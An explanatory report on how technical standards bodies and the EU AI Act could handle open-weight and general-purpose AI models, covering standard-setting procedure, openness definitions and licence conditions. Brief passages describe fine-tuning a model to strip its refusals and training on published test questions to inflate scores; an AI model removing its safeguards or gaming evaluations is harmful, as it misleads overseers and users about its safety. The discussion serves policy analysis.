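# How Technical Standards Can Treat Open AI Platforms and General-Purpose AI Development

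## What technical standards, open AI platforms and general-purpose models are

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or definitions for common use. Expert committees usually write standards by consensus, and following them is voluntary unless a law, contract or purchaser requires it. Europe has about 27,000 standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report. Standards for AI are recent, and much of the European work so far concerns AI systems with a stated purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models are harder to classify because they can do a wide range of tasks and other firms build them into many different products. Open AI platforms are the models, tools, hosting sites and interfaces that outsiders can build on without asking permission each time.

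Standards differ in what they cover. A terminology standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989:2022 for AI, defines basic concepts so that later documents can rely on them. A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers how a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and reviews its own work, so a company could meet the standard and still release a poor model. A test-method standard describes how to measure a property without setting a minimum acceptable result. The ISO/IEC 24029 series does this for the robustness of neural networks, meaning how steady their output stays when the input changes.

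A performance requirement sets the level a product must reach to pass. The clearest examples come from outside AI. EN 17235:2024 covers permanent anchor devices and safety hooks, and the European Commission set threshold levels and classes of performance for these products in a separate regulation. An interface standard lets products from different makers work together. EN 18216:2026 sets data exchange protocols for digital product passports, the electronic records that accompany goods sold in the EU. The European Commission (2026) officially recognized it in July.

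The verb in a standard's clause determines whether the clause is binding. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A committee that cannot agree on a "shall" can often agree on a "should", which lets a company disregard the clause and still conform to the standard.

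### The bodies that write them

Seven bodies or groups of bodies matter most for AI. The counts come from *AI ACT and Standardization*, a data sheet issued in July 2026 by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public quality portal.

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly. It had published 44 standards and had 48 in development.
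- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two of Europe's three official standards organisations, with 18 publications and 35 in development. It writes the standards for the EU's AI Act.
- ETSI, the third official European organisation, covers telecommunications and information technology.
- IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes standards of its own, the Wi-Fi family among them.
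- NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency that issues voluntary guidance; its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models and works with their developers.
- TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and its work extends to generative AI.
- The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, hosts consortia in which companies jointly maintain open-source software and shared specifications.

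### How a European harmonised standard comes about

EU product law often states a required result without saying how to achieve it. In Gândul's example, the law can require a toy to be safe without listing the tests, which a standard then supplies. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. About 3,650 of the 27,000 standards are harmonised. The AI Act, which the EU published in 2024, also sets requirements and leaves the methods to standards.

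*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the standard-setting procedure into six steps. By late October 2026, one AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, had completed all six. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run.

The procedure begins with a request from the European Commission that names the legal provisions needing standards and sets a delivery date. The Commission consults the standards organisations and other interested parties, and seeks the approval of EU governments. The organisations may refuse the request, though they usually accept it even when they doubt they can meet the date. For the AI Act, the Commission adopted its request in May 2023 and revised it in 2025. It lists ten areas for standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and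 conformity assessment. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, a legal class that includes many systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Experts from the national standards bodies then draft the standards in working groups inside JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal working drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The experts normally start from existing ISO/IEC texts, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using standards to block imports. These texts do not always fit. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, has different goals and definitions from those of the quality management system in the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. The secrecy of the drafting has drawn criticism for years, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission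 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a formal request for more openness.

At the third step, the enquiry, the national bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" at the next vote from the country that made it, or delete the disputed passage. Pouget and colleagues note that after a deletion, the finished standard may no longer cover everything in the request. If the response to the enquiry is very hostile, the draft can go back for rewriting and a second round. At the fourth step, the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text, and a "yes" vote should come with only minor edits.

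CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually for sale, which completes the fifth step. At this point it is a European standard with no special legal effect. It gains that effect in the sixth step, if the Commission is satisfied that the text meets its request and the law and cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard's Z annex helps with this check by mapping its clauses to provisions of the law. Bisconti and Galisai describe independent consultants who scrutinise that mapping, but according to Pouget and colleagues, the Commission chose to make the assessment itself for the AI Act.

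The gap between the last two steps is easy to overlook. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already described it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. A company that followed the standard in August had useful guidance but not yet the legal benefit.

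On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. It would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and make standards that support EU law free to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could send some requests for standards to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Adach (2026), writing for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Parliament and the governments still have to agree to the proposal.

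### How a voluntary document gains force

The legal benefit of citation is the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A provider may instead work from the text of the law, but it must then show that its method meets the requirement. A small company without a compliance department may not be able to do this in practice.

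The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, ties the citation of EN 18286 to Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. A provider that fully follows EN 18286 must still show by other means that its data, logging and human oversight satisfy the Act, at least until the Commission cites standards for those too.

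No such route exists yet for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission has not requested any standards for them. The Commission instead points to a voluntary code of practice that providers of these models can use to show compliance. The code does not give providers the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give.

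Contracts can make standards binding without a regulator. A bank that buys access to a model can require the supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier that lets the certificate lapse is then in breach. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, covers the firms that audit and certify AI management systems. Public procurement works similarly. When a ministry names a standard in a tender, EU rules generally require it to accept an equivalent, but the bidder has to prove the equivalence. Requirements in law, contracts and procurement can also differ, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might satisfy the bank without giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

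All three routes need someone who can be held to the standard. That is straightforward with a hosted AI service but much less so with a model that anyone can download, because of how models work.

### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a string of numbers, combines these with its own stored numbers, called weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are essentially random. During training, software compares the model's prediction for a passage of text with the word that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. When the developer stops training, the weights hold whatever the model has learned and can be stored in a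 file. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

An inspector who opens that file finds only numbers, with no clause on medical advice or explosives. Bisconti and Galisai observe that for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. The evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument.

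Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters so that it drafts them in the hospital's style. Someone else might fine-tune it on examples of a model complying with dangerous requests, which weakens the refusals the original developer trained into it. Fine-tuning typically costs a small fraction of what the original training run did. In both cases the result is a derivative model, with weights that differ from the original's.

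What an outsider can do with a model depends on the form of access. With hosted access, the user types into a website or sends requests from a program, and the model runs on machines the provider controls. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, suspend an account, and repair or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Some providers let customers fine-tune the model through the service, but the provider keeps the weights. A user who downloads the model has the weights and can run, alter and copy them on any sufficiently powerful computer. Filters that ran alongside the hosted version are absent unless the user installs them. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

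### Two senses of an open platform

"Open AI platform" can mean two things, which a committee would have to treat differently. The first is openly released models together with the sites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights and others download them, modify them and post the results. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Open-source AI is a stricter category, and the interested organisations disagree about its definition.

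The other meaning of "open platform" is an open interface, a public specification that lets anyone's software connect to anyone's model. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is an example. It gives models a common way to reach outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. The model behind an open interface may be entirely closed, with its weights on the provider's servers, and an open-weight model may have an interface that only one company uses. Standard-setters have long experience with interfaces, from telephone networks to Wi-Fi. Most of the difficulty lies in setting standards for openly released weights, which have few precedents.

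### The trouble with a product that has no fixed use

Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety. Under a food standard, the risk of lead poisoning from a given type of food can be considered acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a certain number of parts per million of lead. Someone who knows no toxicology can apply that rule. It works because the food and its maker can be identified, each jar is much like the next, specialists know how eating lead affects people, and the food does not become a different product after it leaves the factory.

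Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts working on high-risk AI systems will arrive at similar numbers, since the field is too diverse and lacks the decades of experience behind food limits. Repeating a test is also difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose calling a result reproducible if its measured properties stay stable within stated limits. They also argue that a general standard cannot set thresholds for every sector, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose writing general methods once and letting each sector add its own thresholds.

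That remedy depends on knowing a system's sector, and therefore its use. High-risk systems have a defined use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market, and that use determines whether the system counts as high-risk. A general-purpose model, however, is released before anyone has settled what it will be used for. The same weights may end up in a homework helper, a diagnostic aid and a tool for finding software flaws, and the developer may never learn of any of these uses.

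Downloading then removes the other conditions the food rule depends on. A popular open-weight model may soon have thousands of altered copies, made by anyone from large companies to people using pseudonyms. A laboratory's test of the original covers only that file. A digital fingerprint can prove whether a copy is identical to the original, but fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, whether it taught the model to write discharge letters or removed its refusals.

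## Choosing the kind of standard, the body and the moment

Before a committee drafts any clauses, it has to decide what kind of standard to write, which body should write it and when to start. For openly released models, the kind of standard largely determines who can comply. A popular derivative model may come from five people who know each other only by username and have none of a large company's departments or signed procedures.

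### What each kind can require

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both management-system standards. They require a company to record how it manages AI and to correct what goes wrong. An auditor can inspect those records and interview staff. EN 18286 is not specific to any sector, according to its StandICT.eu catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act partly because "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the Act. In ISO's management standards, risk is generally uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives, while in the Act it concerns harm to people. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants and none of them sues, the company may see little risk to itself, but the applicants have still suffered the harm that the Act is meant to prevent.

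CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A buyer may therefore come across two European standards on managing AI, but only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a sales page from the British standards body BSI, advises companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 to build on their existing system, using a mapping to the Act's obligations.

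A management-system standard sets requirements for a company's procedures. A company could hold every required review, record that a model gives dangerous answers, have a manager accept the risk and release the model anyway, and it might still pass the audit. In its checklist for assessing harmonised standards, the Commission prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to those on a company's competence or resources. Article 17 is a special case because the law itself requires a management system.

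A loose group of volunteers would struggle to meet either standard. It has no management to approve a policy, no staff to train and perhaps no one an auditor could still contact a year later. The group could set up a legal entity to take on these duties, as the developers of the Python programming language did, but someone would have to fund and run it.

A test-method standard applies to the model, so who made the model matters much less. It can require a minimum sample size, fixed test conditions and a statement of the result's uncertainty. At the end of 2025, ETUC listed two such documents in preparation: ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO 23282, on evaluating systems that process language. A volunteer with enough computing power can run such a test, and so can a stranger who has downloaded the weights. The test doesn't work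 as a safeguard if nobody sets a passing score, or if developers train the model on the published test questions, which raises its score without making the model better. The result also stops being valid once someone fine-tunes the model.

A documentation template requires a developer to disclose facts such as a model's training data, the tests performed on it, its known weaknesses and the model it was derived from. ISO/IEC 12792:2025 provides a common vocabulary for this information. In the United States, a consortium run by NIST is preparing templates for datasets, models and tests, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting. Volunteers can fill in a template for their own work fairly quickly, but they often cannot describe the original model's training data because its developer never published the details. A usable template therefore has to allow "unknown" as an answer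 and include a field for the parent model's name. If it allows "unknown" too readily, a developer can complete every field while disclosing almost nothing.

Interface specifications are the easiest kind of standard for volunteers. They fix the format of the messages that programs exchange, as ITU-T Y.3172 does for machine learning in 5G networks, and free test software can show whether a program follows the format. The same is true of the protocols that connect AI agents to tools. But a correctly formatted message can contain instructions for a cyberattack, so conformity doesn't show whether the model is safe.

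For open-weight models, standards for documentation and test methods are a better place to start than management-system standards. Both apply to the model file, and anyone who modifies the file can repeat the tests and update the documentation. A management-system standard suits the company that trained the original model, but it would leave out many of the people who later modify the model.

### Formal committees, consortia and governments

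Experts join a formal committee such as JTC 21 or ISO/IEC's SC 42 through their national standards bodies. *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge based on documents and ten off-the-record interviews, contrasts this with ETSI, which companies, universities, public authorities and civil society groups can join directly. Hennessy and Mügge report that JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. Far fewer take part in a given meeting. ETUC counted about 200 registered participants at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen.

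Formal committees are slow, commonly taking 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Participation is unpaid, and some national bodies charge for membership. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to identify other attendees or their employers without consent. During the public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment on the draft without joining the national body.

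A consortium makes its own rules. Many software consortia draft in public, let anyone propose a change and publish the finished text for free. Open-source developers already work like this, so they need less time and money to take part. However, companies usually fund the consortium through membership fees, which often buy them seats on its board. A consortium can publish within months if its members agree. The ITU warns that these faster, unofficial frameworks leave companies with inconsistent rules and let them choose whichever suits them.

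A consortium's specification also gives no presumption of conformity in the EU. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would widen the use of outside technical specifications under conditions set at European level, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report. If Parliament and the governments agree, consortia could become a more serious option for a committee that wants its standard to have legal effect.

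NIST combines government drafting with private standard-setting through its "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with outside contributors and then submits to a private standards organisation. Starting from a draft saves the receiving committee time mostly at the beginning, because the committee still has to resolve comments, hold votes and perhaps rewrite the text.

To join the NIST consortium, an organisation writes a letter describing its expertise and signs a cooperative research agreement. NIST admits qualified applicants in the order they apply. An informal group of developers with no legal entity could hardly sign such an agreement. The public can also see little of the consortium's work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.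 The consortium had about 280 members by then. NIST had just removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and redirected it towards measurement, adoption and innovation, which shows that a government's priorities can change while a standard is being drafted.

Government leadership does not necessarily reduce the influence of large companies. China's market regulator organises leading firms and research institutes to head work on 29 foundational AI standards at ISO and IEC, according to *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026). The regulator also coordinates work on 49 standards for particular industries.

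### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The ITU similarly reports that civil society groups, small companies and many delegations from the Global South lack the time and money to take part, while Big Tech staff attend for "up to 80 hours a week". The ITU takes that figure from a paper by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and it presumably combines the hours of several employees of the same company.

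The Commission's reply cites a March 2025 survey of JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays for some of this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, though both sums cover all their standards work, not only AI.

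The survey does not settle the dispute. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check because even JTC 21's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text, and someone paid to attend every meeting will usually have more influence than a volunteer with little time.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objects that conflict-of-interest rules would shut out AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs and who will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to let the companies' employees take part, but not to keep their affiliations secret. The Commission defended withholding the affiliations mainly by citing CEN-CENELEC's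 commercial interests and business model. The European Ombudsman has since pressed the Commission for more transparency.

The EU funds organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers to take part in standards work, but no equivalent exists for people who maintain open models. The civil society groups that the Commission and ETUC name as participants do not include an association of open-source developers. Some maintainers may attend through an employer or a national delegation, but the survey results that the Commission quotes do not count them separately. A committee without them could easily write a clause that assumes every developer has a compliance officer. Confidentiality makes this harder to fix, because the committee cannot post a working draft on Hugging Face and ask what would go wrong.

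### How JTC 21 fell behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, reported in 2026 that a model stays at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change roughly 11 times during an 18-month standards project and 22 times during a 36-month one.

JTC 21 has needed longer than that. The Commission originally requested the standards by April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The committee missed the April deadline. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the missed deadline as August 2025, and the committee had not delivered the standards by then either.

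CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two organizations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, but if the result was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and publish. JTC 21 would start work on the next version immediately and deal with the enquiry comments there.

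This saves time by postponing disagreement until after publication. A national body can support a draft overall, point out a serious fault and then find the same fault in the published standard. CEN-CENELEC calls the procedure exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry remains open to everyone, but the measure relies heavily on the promised second version to correct such faults.

It also did not address the supply of technical expertise. At the Copenhagen plenary a month later, Commission officials described a shortage of it as a main cause of the delay. ETUC's account of the drafts is consistent with this. The group working on datasets needed more contributions, the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and the cybersecurity group had begun a full rewrite after a Commission review.

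EN 18286 was further along. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and the Commission cited it in October. The citation came 41 months after the Commission's first request and covered one of the ten areas requested. The boards had wanted the standards in their package available by the end of 2026, but in late October EN 18286 was still the only one the Commission had cited.

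The delay also changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only once standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers will have to comply from those dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

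### The wait for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the Commission chose to try the code of practice before requesting standards. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030 (*EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex). A year later, the Commission had still made no request.

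The 2030 estimate looks reasonable. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first citation would come in June 2030. A committee could finish sooner by learning from the code or using the shorter procedures in the October 2026 proposal. It could also take longer, because testing a model with no fixed use is harder than describing a quality management system.

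The legal duties apply whether or not a standard exists. Providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### Standardising early or late

The case for starting early is that companies will otherwise set the rules themselves. Just Security argues that when a provider has to show compliance and no standard exists, its internal documents gradually become the working definition of the law. The first courts and regulators to hear a case will probably refer to those documents because they have little else to consult. A standards committee may have too many corporate members, but trade unions and consumer groups can at least read its drafts and object.

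Just Security illustrates the harm with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The article argues that no published limit on errors existed to force a correction. That is plausible, but a limit would have helped only if someone had measured the errors and had the power to stop the system.

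Open weights are another reason to set a standard soon. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so each year without a standard leaves more models in circulation that never had to meet one.

A committee that does not wait may standardise the wrong thing. In the United States, employers who use AI hiring tools still work under federal guidelines written in 1978 for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. The guidelines gave employers a useful way to measure unfair differences between groups, but neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for machine learning. An early AI test could also stay in use for decades after it stopped measuring anything important. Bertuzzi warns of the opposite danger in the Commission's approach, that technology and regulation may change so much during the wait that the standards are no longer relevant when they arrive.

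Trying out a code first can give a committee evidence it would otherwise lack, such as which tests developers can repeat and which documents regulators use, but only if someone collects and publishes the results. If the evidence stays inside the companies and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, a committee starting in 2027 will know little more than one starting in 2025.

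When to write a standard depends more on how fast its content will go out of date than on general arguments about timing. Definitions, documentation fields and rules for reporting a test can last for years. A list of dangerous capabilities to test for, or the score that should cause concern, may be obsolete within months. A committee can therefore start early on the durable parts and put off the rest.

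### A stable core with annexes

The obvious compromise is a standard with a stable core and annexes that the committee revises quickly. The core might require every developer to test for certain types of harm and report the results in a fixed form, while an annex lists the current tests. However, annexes are not automatically quick to revise.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, the basic vocabulary for AI, in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the national bodies had approved an amendment to cover generative AI, with comments still to resolve. The amendment had taken about three years, even though a vocabulary is much less contentious than a list of safety tests.

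The Commission cites a particular edition of a harmonised standard, so a company that switches to a revised annex may lose the presumption of conformity until the Commission assesses and cites the new text. That gives the company a reason to keep using the old test. The October 2026 proposal would let companies use some interim results of standards work to show conformity before the final standard is ready. This could shorten the wait if the rule also covers revisions.

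An annex can be updated quickly only if it has a named group to maintain it, a shorter approval procedure than the core standard and an expiry date. The expiry date matters most because an outdated test otherwise stays in force whenever the experts are too busy to replace it. When the date arrives, the committee has to renew the test, replace it or admit that it has no good test at present.

Even when an annex can be revised quickly, the revision does not update models already in circulation. A developer that tested its weights in March may have disbanded by the time the annex changes in September, while thousands of people still use the file. A claim of conformity for an open-weight model should therefore name the edition of the annex and the exact file tested, so that later users can see how old the evidence is.

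## Defining openness so that it can be checked

A standard that treats open models differently from closed ones needs a way to tell them apart. The word "open" is not enough, because developers use it both for releases that include everything from the training data to the final weights and for a single downloadable file with conditions attached. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites research by Paris and colleagues that identified 98 concepts of openness across different fields. If a clause read only "the model shall be open", two inspectors could justifiably reach opposite verdicts on the same release.

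### Breaking "open" into parts

Software is simpler in this respect. Programmers write and edit source code, so a company that publishes the code under a suitable licence gives others most of what they need to change the program. A model has more ingredients, and its developer can publish some and withhold the rest. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that policymakers should therefore assess each component separately, since a model can have open weights and closed training data. This gives a committee several smaller questions that an inspector can answer:

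- Weights: can anyone download the file, and does its digital fingerprint match the one in the claim?
- Architecture: is there public code that defines the model's layers, so that the weights will run?
- Training code: does the release include the programs and settings that produced the weights?
- Data: can outsiders get the datasets, or only a description of them?
- Evaluation results: which tests did the developer run, in which versions, and with what scores?
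- Documentation: does it cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to use it?
- Licence: what terms apply to each of these items?

Each component's licence needs checking because the components differ legally. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) notes that weights are data rather than program code and recommends an open-data licence for them. Some developers use software licences instead, but the effect of these on weights is legally untested. According to figures cited in the paper, about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had no licence at all. If copyright covers an unlicensed model or dataset, people can easily download it but have no legal right to alter it or pass it on.

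### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The non-profit also maintains the best-known definition of open-source software and approves licences under it. The AI definition sets out four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the material a developer would want for making changes, so the AI definition also lists what a release must contain.

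The developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. It must also provide "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This must describe all the data in full, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available data and any data available from third parties, including paid data, and explain where to get it. It does not have to release the data itself, as BigDATAwire (2024) noted when the definition came out.

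An inspector can easily confirm that the lists exist and the links work, but will find it much harder to establish whether someone could build a "substantially equivalent" system from them. The definition sets no tolerance, such as a maximum difference in test scores, and the only direct check is to train a second model, which can cost millions. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that developers must share any training data that the law lets people copy and reshare, whereas the definition asks only for a list of publicly available data. A standard that refers to the definition should specify which text applies.

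The requirements are the same whether a developer calls its release a system, a model or weights, so "open source weights" must also come with the data information and the training code. The Initiative reviews legal documents but not individual AI systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that someone will have to check the systems too, because an approved licence does not show that the developer has released the rest of the required material.

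### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's framework separates two meanings of "open". White and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the material a developer releases, and "openness" for whether the licences let people use it freely. The framework defines three classes of completeness, and each higher class includes everything in the class below it.

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. The two cards are short documents that summarise the model and its training data.
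- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting software.
- Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

The framework has 17 components, including two optional ones, sample outputs and metadata. A release qualifies for a class only if the developer releases every required component under an accepted licence. If the weights carry a restrictive licence, the release gets no class, whatever else the developer publishes. White and colleagues make an exception for training datasets, which they accept under any licence or none. A model can therefore reach the top class even if later users have no clear right to redistribute its data.

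A system either meets the Open Source AI Definition or does not. White and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the classes in the Linux Foundation's framework for degrees of openness. A developer can earn a higher class by publishing more, but gets no partial credit for a licence that is only somewhat restrictive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes both the definition and the framework as treating openness as a spectrum.

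*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative's proposed definition drew on 11 components of the Model Openness Framework. The final definition falls roughly between the framework's Class II and Class I, since it requires the code that prepared the data but not the datasets. A Class III release with no training code would not meet the definition.

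Much of the framework takes little work to check, which helps volunteers. The developer fills in a machine-readable file with the location of each component and a standard identifier for its licence, and a free web tool works out the class and issues a badge. The file also has a field for the original model, which an inspector needs because, as White and colleagues report, some people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and then publish the result under a permissive one without the right to do so.

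However, the developer makes all the entries, and the framework relies on the public to dispute false ones. Software can confirm that a data card exists but not that it is accurate. A committee would also have to fix inconsistent wording before using the framework in a standard. For example, the framework states that developers "SHOULD" distribute training code as open-source software and also that they "MUST" release it under an approved open-source licence, so the committee would have to choose one verb.

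### The EU's conditions

In the EU, the definition of openness has legal consequences. The AI Act exempts providers of some openly released general-purpose models from part of its requirements, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the conditions for this exemption (European Commission, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it will base its enforcement on them.

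The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If it leaves out any of these rights, the provider loses the exemption. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for specific uses

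A licence can still require users to credit the developer or to release modified versions under the same terms. For security reasons, the provider may verify who is downloading the model, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use except those that ensure attribution and sharing on comparable terms. Another allows a developer to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. An inspector can find a user limit in a licence within minutes, but deciding whether a ban on giving medical advice is proportionate takes legal judgement, and competent lawyers might disagree. The Open Source AI Definition avoids this problem by requiring that people can use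 the system for any purpose.

The provider also must not charge for the model. It can sell optional support or a premium version, but it cannot offer the model solely through its own website if users have to pay or see paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as charging too, unless the provider uses the data only for security.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a product. The conditions do not require training code, a data card or evaluation results.

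A provider that meets all the conditions no longer has to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities
- prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

A provider that qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category based mainly on how much computing power was used in training. Providers of those models have all the usual duties and some extra ones, whatever the licence.

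The Commission keeps the copyright and training-content duties because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. This reason is sensible, but it applies equally to the training process and test results, which are part of the technical documentation that the exemption removes. A hospital comparing an open model with a closed one might therefore receive more documentation about the closed model, although it could run more of its own tests on the open one.

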